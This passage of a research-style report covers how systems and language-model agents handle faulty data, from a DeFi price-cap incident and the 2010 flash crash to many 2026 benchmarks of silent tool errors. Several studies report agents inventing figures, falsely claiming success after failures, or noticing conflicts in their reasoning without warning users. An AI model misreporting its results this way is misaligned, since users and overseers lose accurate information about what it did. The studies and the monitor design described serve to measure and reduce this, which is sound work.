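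Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk, another risk adviser to Aave, disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, a follow-up post, blames a mismatch between two settings with different limits and denies that the design of either the cap or the updating program was at fault. In it, the company accepts responsibility as the operator but calls the incident a narrow edge case. The reference rate had gone more than a year without an update, so it needed to rise by 6.1%. The true rate rises by only 0.06 to 0.08% a week, so with regular updates the 3% limit would never have mattered.

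LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the failure to Chaos Labs' program, which was supposed to produce updates that complied with the known, fixed 3% limit in Aave's code. LlamaRisk adds that the error would have appeared in every simulation. Even comparing the new cap with the current rate would have caught it before the update went out.

Both companies have an interest in their version, since Chaos Labs built the program and LlamaRisk was asking for the power to approve such updates. But LlamaRisk's explanation is stronger. This was the program's first update to the cap, which is when the existing value is most likely to be old. Chaos Labs has also said it will add the comparison LlamaRisk described, with a margin for expected growth.

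A forum user asked whether Aave could pause liquidations after a suspicious fall in the rate. Chaos Labs replied that this might weaken the protection, because the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. That is a good reason to keep the cap on new loans, but a weaker one for letting bots seize collateral immediately, since a short pause on liquidations would not let an attacker borrow any more. But in a real crash, the pause would have the same drawback as a limit on Moonwell's liquidations.

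### Trading programs that stopped during the flash crash

When many agents halt at once, they can harm people who never used the doubtful data. This happened in the US stock market during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

Much of the market's liquidity, the supply of offers that lets people trade quickly near the current price, comes from firms whose programs constantly offer to buy and sell. These firms earn a small fraction of a penny per share and depend on accurate data. In interviews for the CFTC and SEC's joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, such firms named data integrity as their greatest concern. They had built in automatic stops for data that looked questionable.

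As prices plunged that afternoon, many of these programs paused. The prices were mostly real, but they had moved so far and so fast that they resembled errors, and heavy trading had delayed some of the data feeds. During the pause, staff had to judge whether the prices were genuine and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms resumed trading with fewer or less generous offers, and others withdrew from the market.

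With so few real offers left, some sell orders met bids of a penny, which firms had posted only because a rule required them always to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The investigators traced the crash to a very large automated sale of futures contracts and did not consider delayed data its main cause, but they found that doubts about data had influenced what traders did.

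Each firm's decision to stop was reasonable by the rule for p. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a minute and could lose $1 million by trading on false prices. It should pause for a minute if the probability that the prices are false is above 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. But C here includes only the firm's own lost earnings, not the loss to an investor whose shares sell for a penny because nobody else is bidding.

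That loss also depends on how many firms stop. If ten firms each supply a tenth of the offers, a pause by one of them has little effect on the market. But if all ten react to the same fall in price, the offers disappear together and the price falls further, which gives any remaining firm a reason to stop as well. An exchange can avoid this by pausing all trading, because nobody can sell into an empty market while trading is closed. The main exchange for share-index futures paused trading for five seconds during the crash, and prices there began to recover soon after it reopened.

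## Whether language-model agents notice wrong tool results

An agent can halt or switch to another source only if something flags a doubtful reading. Most checks are separate programs, but a language-model agent could in principle check results itself, because it can read them and judge whether they make sense.

A language-model agent works entirely from text. Before each step, the software that runs it assembles the context, a text containing the agent's instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model reads the context and writes either an answer or a tool call. After a call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the context, and passes the context back to the model.

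Suppose a language model runs the haulage company's purchasing agent, and the price tool returns £1.109 a litre for Stoke instead of £1.190. The model copies the price into a calculator, which gives £22,180 for 20,000 litres instead of £23,800. It then orders the diesel and reports the total to a manager. The price, total and order in the model's context now agree because they all come from the same mistake.

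An error such as "503 Service Unavailable" would have given the model a reason to try again. The model can identify £1.109 as suspect only by comparing it with something else, such as the price in Leeds, and nothing in the result prompts that comparison.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in live commercial services. One of them searches for people by job and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 staff found 28,417 people. The same search for "vice_president" found none, because the service didn't recognise the term. When the researchers wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and reported 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Every reply carried the success code 200 and no error message.

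### Detection with and without an error message

Kraishan measured how much an error message helps agents notice a fault. The 24 tasks used simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a share-trading account. In each trial with a fault, one tool call went wrong, usually early in the task, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials across six models and excluded 226 because the planned fault never occurred, for example when the agent never called the affected tool. The table shows how often agents treated a result as a problem.

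| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error: the request timed out | 91.6% |
| Error: the tool is unavailable | 91.2% |
| Error: the parameter name is unknown | 91.2% |
| A wrong value in the right format | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and unknown parameters about equally often, at 91.3% overall, although a timeout calls for trying again, a missing tool for finding another way, and an unknown parameter for correcting the call. They noticed wrong values much less often. This supports Kraishan's conclusion that agents react more to the error signal than to the content of a result. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at about the same point in the tasks, so timing doesn't explain the gap between them.

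The bottom row matters too, because some of the wrong values that agents flagged would have drawn a complaint even if they had been correct. If agents flag 26.8% of results whatever they contain, the share of the remaining wrong values that they caught is

(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

An agent's doubts are weak evidence of a silent error. If one result in 100 is wrong, only about 2% of the results that an agent flags at these rates will be wrong. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

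Kraishan used another language model to decide whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. He gave this model one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but didn't tell it whether there had been a fault. Its decisions matched Kraishan's own labels in 85.9% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but such errors probably can't explain a gap of 32 points.

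### Recovery after a fault

Kraishan also measured recovery, and counted an agent as recovered if the environment at the end of the trial exactly matched its state after a separate fault-free run by the same model. This avoids blaming a fault for a task that the model couldn't do anyway. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of about 60% may mean that the fault did no harm.

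Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%. The rate after a wrong value was 60.4%, but this may overstate how often agents noticed the error, because the fault changed only what the agent read, not the environment. An agent that repeats a false bank balance to the user leaves the account unchanged, so it can count as having recovered.

Overall, agents that noticed a fault did not recover more often. They recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened when Kraishan also controlled for the model.

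### Whether reasoning helps

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair reasoned at length before acting and the other did not. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the others, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate.

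Three pairs are too few to support a general rule. The difference in noticing was large for Qwen (16.6 points), but the difference for DeepSeek (4.0 points) could be due to chance. Reasoning models may also have dealt with some faults in their private reasoning without mentioning them, which this measure would miss.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on existing benchmarks, with and without "noise" in the user's requests or the tool results. Tool noise included failed calls, missing data, false facts, misleading statements and irrelevant text. The noise lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, tool noise reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 81% to 61%.

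The researchers conclude that reasoning models are mostly less robust than others, but their figures for tool noise don't clearly support this. On the customer-service tasks, they tested eight models with and without reasoning, and six lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without. Given these figures and Kraishan's results, it is unclear whether reasoning helps or hurts.

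Wang and colleagues also found that failed calls did more damage than any other kind of tool noise, including false facts. Their study measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they noticed a fault, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that silent errors are the most dangerous. An agent can understand an error message and still have no way to get the information it needs. Similarly, Kraishan's agents noticed a missing tool 91.2% of the time but often failed to recover.

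Ordinary accidents may not cause a drop of the same size. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the noise, and they tuned its instructions to lower the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

### How far success falls

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated silent errors from explicit ones and measured how many tasks agents still completed. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each require several tools, such as finding a share price and converting it into euros. A fault is either temporary, in which case a second call to the same tool works, or permanent, in which case the agent has to use another tool. If no other tool will do, the agent should stop and report the problem.

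The table shows the share of tasks that four of the nine models completed with a standard prompt.

| Model | No fault | Temporary, explicit | Temporary, silent | Permanent, explicit | Permanent, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 22.8% | 7.3% |
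| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 3.3% | 18.8% | 2.3% |

Temporary faults give the clearest comparison because the agent can repair them by calling the tool again, whether or not there is an error message. Temporary explicit errors did not reduce Qwen's performance, but it failed nearly every task with a temporary silent error. Most of that difference must come from Qwen not noticing the silent errors.

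A careful reader would have questioned many of the silent errors. They included physically impossible values, missing fields, self-contradictory results and answers unrelated to the request.

The standard prompt may have made agents too trusting, because it required every fact to come from a tool and told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. A second prompt kept this rule but warned that tools might return unusable data. On tasks with temporary silent errors, the warning raised Gemini's completion rate from 6.8% to 43.3% and Claude's from 5.8% to 27.8%. These models could therefore recognise many of the errors but rarely did so without the warning.

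Even with the warning, agents across all nine models recovered from about 81% of temporary explicit errors but only 28% of temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for explicit errors and 18% for silent ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that model size helped less with recovery than with ordinary tasks. Among six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults but only 5 points in recovery.

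In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested four DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 models on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, all with silent errors. With extended reasoning switched off, the models completed 10.9% of the tasks on their own and 28.1% when a separate program checked the results. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which contains more than 15,000 test cases, found that agents with high success rates on clean data did much worse when their inputs, especially tool results, were altered.

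### How a wrong value spreads

A wrong value does more harm once the agent uses it in another call. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PlanBench-XL*, using 327 retail tasks and 1,665 simulated tools. Agents had to search for the tools they needed and combine at least five of them. In some tests, the researchers replaced useful tools with faulty ones but always left at least one way to finish the task. For example, a request for a refund's status might return an error message or the status "tuna".

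Silent errors reduced accuracy more than explicit errors or tools that did a similar but different job. After a silent error, agents used the false value in a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9% and Llama 3.3 70B in 75.5%. No agent used an error message in a later tool call.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% without faulty tools to about 30% when only one working route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The 11.4% therefore reflects the difficulty of a long route as well as the faults. In failed runs with faulty tools, agents had usually found a useful tool before they made an unhelpful call, so even an agent that rejects a bad result may then choose the wrong next step.

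### Why most agents recovered in one study

Agents did much better in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They altered one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered results.

The study covered 3,175 altered runs, three models and six kinds of alteration. Of the runs that the researchers judged, 87.5% still reached the correct answer, but 54.8% did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. Only about a third of the judged runs both reached the answer and mentioned the error. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the setting, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually failed to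 notice fluent, false evidence, which fits Kraishan's results.

Correct results from later tool calls probably explain much of the high recovery rate. An agent that reads a false date in one article may find the true one in its next search without suspecting the first article. In ToolMaze, an agent usually gets the correct value only if it repeats the call or chooses another tool, and it has no reason to do either unless it doubts the first result.

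The type of task matters too. HotpotQA questions are about public facts, so a model may have learned the answers in training, which is impossible for the status of an invented customer's refund. Liu and colleagues also chose values that common sense could not supply. An agent answering a question can revise its answer until it gives it, but an agent that has booked a flight or sent an email based on a false value may be unable to undo the action.

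Recovery was also more likely in the HotpotQA runs because every one had succeeded before the researchers altered it, while the models in the ToolMaze table failed 23% to 58% of tasks even without a fault. This explains some of the difference between the studies, but not Claude's fall from 77.0% to 5.8%.

When an agent recovers from a false tool result without acknowledging it, the user who asked the question benefits, but the fault remains. Nobody learns that the tool returned false data, and the next agent to use it may not find the correct value elsewhere.

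### Faults in real systems

All of these experiments used faults that researchers had designed. Li and colleagues instead let twelve models encounter faults that already existed in live services. In 94 runs, the agent's last search returned no records because the service didn't recognise one of the search terms. Agents tried another term in only 11 of these runs and never succeeded. One searched for staff in "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the service's accepted term was "it".

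In 41% of the 94 runs, agents told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Agents rarely retried, but most answers expressed some doubt, which suggests that agents did not always trust the result. When a search returned real records, agents did not claim that none existed, so the false claims came from the empty results rather than from a general habit of reporting that nothing was found.

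A language model classified these answers, and the runs came from only a few services. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services. They published a record of every call, so others can check the results.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. In one of them, a bug stored a web server's error page where a language model expected material for a news digest. The error text was readable but arrived as ordinary content, and the model treated it as news. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a website that hosts AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the user.

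About 70% of the silent failures were discovered by a person reading the system's output, while most of the automatic tests found no fault. That percentage comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant that also helped build the system, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. It also excludes undiscovered failures.

### Newer models

Some of the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones handle explicit errors well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and interfered with their requests. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case, while the older GPT-4o mini failed some. Most of the faults were explicit, such as a refused request or a limit on how often the agent could call the service, so this is only weak evidence about silent errors.

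Wang and Saxena's trading experiment gives more direct evidence that a newer model can treat the content of an input as suspect, though not reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna usually did so with replayed hoaxes but always sold in response to a fake press release.

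## What makes language-model agents check and correct wrong results

An agent can check a wrong result without correcting it. Suppose the haulage company's purchasing agent doubts Stoke's price of £1.109 and calls the price tool again. The depot's software still holds the clerk's typing mistake, so the tool returns the same price and the agent orders the diesel.

To correct a wrong value, an agent has to check it, obtain the true value and then prefer that value to the false one:

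share of wrong values corrected = a × b × c

The share of wrong values that an agent corrects is a × b × c, where a is the share it checks, b is the share of those checks that produce the true value, and c is how often the agent then uses that value. With a at 50%, b at 80% and c at 90%, the agent corrects 36% of wrong values. An instruction to check everything would raise this to 72%. But if every check reads the same faulty record, b is zero and the agent corrects nothing, however often it checks.

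### How often false results replace right answers

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested 14 models with three tools that returned false results. In the first test, agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions, and another language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible false answer. In the second, they summarised papers and novels using a sub-agent, a separate language model whose report contained a false claim. In the third, they solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. The researchers multiplied or divided the executor's results by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

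The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent used the planted false value in its final answer. The last column of the table gives this rate for questions the agent had usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Adoption rate where the agent knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
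| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, since a model's training data can't include last week's election. But agents also gave up correct answers about facts that don't change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. In arithmetic, the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but adopted the false result in about half or more of those.

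Agents rejected some implausible values. In the code tests, they adopted 56.3% of false results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. From search results, they adopted 12.6% of unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and 36.9% of invented names and impossible numbers.

The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They adopted the false answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

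The search figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake on a web page. Every search on a question returned results edited to remove the true answer and support the same false one. An accident would rarely corrupt all the sources in the same way. The code executor's fault is more realistic, because a unit error also multiplies every result by a constant.

Errors in two tools at once did much more damage. In 54 tasks, agents had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. They got over 98% right when the tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

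### Doubts that never reach the user

Many agents seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Nearly every model ran more code when the executor's results were false. Two Qwen models provide their full reasoning, so the researchers could read what they wrote before giving a false answer. In the code tests, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases and the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%.

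The models rarely warned the user. The smaller Qwen model did so in none of these 355 cases, and the larger one in 12 of 173. Across all the models and both the search and code tests, 4.2% of answers with a false value included a warning. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the figure is 1.5%.

The "conflicts" included remarks about rounding and formatting, so the 88% and 96% overstate how often the models flagged the value itself as suspect. The mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence. In those cases the agent had the true answer and still chose the false one, so c was the weak point.

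The instructions may partly explain why agents adopted the false numbers. Agents were instructed to use the tool to solve the problem, and an agent that follows this closely will report the tool's number. In a related test with six models, the adoption rate was 40.2% when the false number came from the executor and 1.8% when the user stated it. Models can therefore reject the same false numbers in another setting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, however, because the two versions also differed in whether the agent had a tool to call.

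### Prompts and labels

The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told agents to compare the result with what they already knew. "Verify" told them to make one substantially different check if the result conflicted with their knowledge or with the task. "Disclose" told them to report any conflict to the user. The table gives average adoption rates for six models.

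| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" had the largest effect on search and sub-agents, but when the results were true, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for search and 4.4 for sub-agents. "Verify" caused no such loss, so the paper recommends it as the better balance.

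Most of the loss in search came from Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were true, while none of the other five models lost more than a point. The instruction probably led Qwen to skip the search and answer from memory, since it received a false search result on only about half of the questions, down from 90%. A developer could therefore test "Compare" on a particular model before ruling it out.

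The "Verify" instruction worked best with the code executor, where an agent can often work out the answer in another way. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate there from 60.4% to 31.3%. A second web search could only return the same false answer, and a second sub-agent call returned the same summary. Those tests are hard for an instruction to check because any gain had to come from the agent's own knowledge.

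Labels that describe a result's reliability helped less. Labeling search results as "low" reliability and telling agents to consider the label reduced the adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%. A "high" label left it almost unchanged, at 74.9%. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. Someone also has to know which results deserve the "low" label, and a tool that returned a wrong value by accident would probably label it "high".

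### Further training and steering

Training the models further did little to reduce adoption. The researchers tried four methods on three models:

- Training on successful runs with true results.
- Adding successful runs in which a model had resisted a false result.
- Training on pairs of answers, with a preference for the one that resisted.
- Rewarding correct answers, whether the search results were true or false.

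Only the preference method lowered the adoption rate for all three models, by between 1 and 5 points. Training on examples of resistance sometimes made results worse. GPT-OSS 20B's adoption rate rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and its accuracy with true results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. The training sets contained only 64 examples of resistance and 327 preference pairs, so the results don't rule out a benefit from larger sets.

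Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *PALADIN* and reported much larger gains. They created more than 50,000 training examples by inserting failures into records of agents using tools and having GPT-5 write suitable recovery steps, such as trying again, switching tools or stopping. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and follows the remedy listed for it.

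On the researchers' own test, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.8% of failures before training and 89.7% afterwards. It falsely claimed success after 71% of failures before training and about 17% afterwards. Without the list of remedies, the trained model recovered from only 61.4% of failures.

These gains don't contradict the poor outcome of further training on false search results. PALADIN deals mostly with explicit errors, such as timeouts, and the agent can use an error message to look up a matching known failure. Stoke's price of £1.109 matches no known failure because it looks like any other price. The test also favours the method, because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the answers, using guidelines that specified the expected remedies.

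*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* also examined three models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, just after the first result from the code executor. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to distinguish true results from false ones, using only cases in which the model went on to accept the result. The classifiers did this almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.993 on a scale where chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The activations therefore contained information about the error even when the model passed it on.

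Activation steering is an attempt to use this information by adding the typical difference between the two sets of activations while the model writes. Mild steering lowered Qwen's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its share of correct answers from 23% to 29%. Gemma's adoption rate fell from 28% to 25%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 17% to 7%, which shows that a model can repeat false values less often without finding the true ones more often. Strong steering nearly eliminated adoption in Qwen, but it also cut accuracy with true results from 100% to 10%.

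### What a second attempt needs

Tao and Yin separated checking from correcting in ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks such as finding the store with the highest revenue in a small table. The agent attempts each task twice, once with true tool results and once with a program that alters a result before the agent sees it. The program never changes the table itself, so the agent can still find the right answer.

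With a GPT model and 118 tasks, success fell by between 26 and 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent:

| Agent software | Success with true results | Success with corruption | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

These drops in success understate the harm a false result does, because in some runs the agent never called a tool whose result the program could alter. With smolagents, only 74% of runs received a false result. If the whole loss came from those runs, their success rate fell by about 53 percentage points.

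Tao and Yin then compared four methods, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks. The first was a single attempt. The second added another attempt, which started from the original question without seeing the first answer. In the third, called "verification", the second attempt received the first answer as an untrusted claim and had to check it against the data. The fourth added a checklist of units, filters, labels and other likely sources of error to both attempts. In the methods with two attempts, the second answer counted.

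| Method | Success with corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.89 | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 1.00 | 36 seconds |
| Verification | 0.90 | 34 seconds |
| Verification with checklist | 0.97 | 40 seconds |

A plain second attempt did best, although nobody had asked the agent to check anything. This is probably because the program altered only the first suitable result in each task, so the agent usually received the true data on the second attempt. The test is a good model of a brief glitch, but a second attempt won't fix a lasting fault, such as a weather service that has switched to Fahrenheit.

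Verification was probably better than its score of 0.90 suggests. It scored only about 0.92 even with true results, so corruption accounted for little of the shortfall. Two people who graded a separate sample of 20 tasks judged verification successful on all of them, while the automatic scorer accepted only 80%. They also judged the plain second attempt successful on 100% of the tasks, the checklist on 95% and the single attempt on 80%. The experiment therefore supports making a second attempt of some kind, but doesn't show that a plain one beats verification.

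To test how much depended on the data, Tao and Yin ran a control with 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Each agent first received a false result and gave a wrong answer. In the second stage, some agents started again from the question, while others reviewed their earlier work. Both groups received a new result, either true or false, and attempted each question twice.

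| Second stage | Fresh result true | Fresh result false |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review earlier work | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The outcome depended almost entirely on b in the formula. Agents used a true value when they received one, even after they had given a wrong answer. Only one agent failed after receiving a true value, because it kept requesting more rows of data until it ran out of steps.

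The agents that received a second false result could still have found the truth, because only that one calculation was corrupted. They could have read the original rows or checked a false average against a sum and a count, but none did. In the review runs, the second false result agreed with the first, which removed an obvious reason to look further. When the fresh result was true, agents made other queries in 10 of the 48 reviews.

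The first stage also showed that a test can easily make agents look robust if it leaves the true value elsewhere in the result. Each result gave the answer in three formats. Agents got none of the 24 questions right when the researchers altered all three formats, but got 20 right when they altered only one.

In a larger experiment, the program could keep altering results throughout a task. Agents adopted the false answer after making a relevant check in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check returned corrupted data. Only one of the other 23 contained a true value that the scoring program could identify. Unlike the Qwen models, which ignored the right answer, these agents mostly failed to obtain it. One possible explanation is that agents defer to a tool over their own calculation but accept a correction from another tool result.

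### A monitor that checks the answer

A separate program can also check an agent's answer before it reaches the user. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested such a monitor with four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, introducing nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. Without a monitor, agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs, gave a false or unsupported one in 17.3%, and reported a failure or gave no result in the remaining 37.1%. The paper calls the false or unsupported answers "fabricated", although many followed correctly from false data.

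Agents fabricated answers most often when data was truncated or otherwise degraded, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. This fault left the data unchanged in 84 runs, so the fabrication rate was probably higher among agents that did receive incomplete data. When agents were denied access to a file, they fabricated an answer in only 15.3% of runs.

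Kaynar and colleagues confirmed that the content of a tool's result affected how often agents fabricated answers. When they interfered with the same tool calls, agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable.

The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error appeared, it reviewed each step and could suggest a different approach. It then examined the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

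- It looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and objected if it found none of them.
- If the answer contained nothing it could check, it asked the agent to restate the result.
- It recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received.
- It asked a language model whether the agent had answered a different question.

An objection didn't block an answer, because the agent could revise the answer and submit it again. This limited the harm from false alarms. An early version of the check, which only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, had objected to 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

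The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than the checks. A version that used only code to examine the final answer still reached 54.7% correct and 13.4% fabricated. The full monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 agent steps.

It helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted, because it started supervising only after a visible error. The check on sums didn't help either, since $32,000 was the correct total of the rows that had arrived. A rule on the expected number of rows would have caught this error.

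A prompt that told agents to report missing data and never invent values had a similar limitation. It reduced fabrication from about 15% to 6% when agents were denied access to a file, but when the data was truncated, the rate was 40%, slightly higher than without the prompt. An agent that thinks its data is complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

When Kaynar and colleagues also tested the agents without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so reasoning apparently helped agents doubt bad data but not find the right answer.

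### Financial advice on manipulated data

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), later published as *Sell Me This Stock*, studied agents that give investment advice. The published version replayed 23-turn conversations with eight models, once with true market data and once with manipulated data. In 65% to 99% of turns with manipulated data, the advice didn't fit the customer's stated risk tolerance.

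The usual measure of quality barely changed, so a company that watched only that measure would have seen no problem. It scores whether a recommendation is relevant in general, so a risky share can score as well as a safe one, even for a cautious saver.

Tao and Yin cite this work for the finding that agents' advice doesn't necessarily improve when they verify their own work or detect the contamination. The formula predicts this when b is low. An agent that realises a share's risk rating is false still doesn't know the true rating, so detecting the error doesn't by itself protect the customer. The agent also has to get the true rating elsewhere, leave the share out, or tell the customer that it can't judge the risk.

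### Why checking prompts gave different results

The instruction to "verify" made agents adopt false values less often with all three tools, but Kraishan found no benefit from a prompt that asked agents to check results. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The tasks gave agents different ways to check results. A model can often solve an arithmetic problem or recall a fact without a tool. In Kraishan's simulated file systems and trading accounts, it can't know a file's contents or an account's balance from memory, so it has to make another tool call to check them.

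The faults also lasted for different lengths of time. Kraishan's faults affected only one call, so an agent could come across the true value later without being told to look for it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the fault continued throughout the task, so an agent might never have considered another answer without a prompt to question the result.

The choice of measure may matter most. The adoption rate measures how often the false value appears in the answer, whereas Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run. By Kraishan's measure, agents did almost as well after a silent error as with no fault, so even a perfect prompt could have added only about 3 points. A study of that size could easily miss such a small improvement.

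Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested a different remedy in *Same Error, Different Recovery* and found a similar split. After a tool failed, their software repeated the error message in a new user turn and added a sentence of advice, such as to try the same call again. On the explicit errors in ToolMaze, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, it produced no measurable gain. Some of those tasks contain silent errors, which have no message to repeat. On the others, the remedy may have had a benefit that went undetected because there was little room for improvement.

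Prompts helped most when another call could return the true value. In ToolMaze, the warning about unusable data raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate by 36.5 points on temporary silent errors. When every web search returned the same false answer, the instruction to "verify" reduced the rate at which agents adopted that answer by only about 5 points. The studies used different models and tasks, and many of ToolMaze's errors were easier to spot, so the difference between these results doesn't measure exactly how much access to true data helps.

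A prompt for the purchasing agent should therefore name a source that doesn't share the depot's error. An instruction to "check unusual prices" might only make the agent call the same tool again. The instruction "If a price differs from this morning's by more than 5p, confirm it with the depot by phone" would have caught the wrong price of £1.109, as long as whoever answered read the price from the pump and not from the same database.
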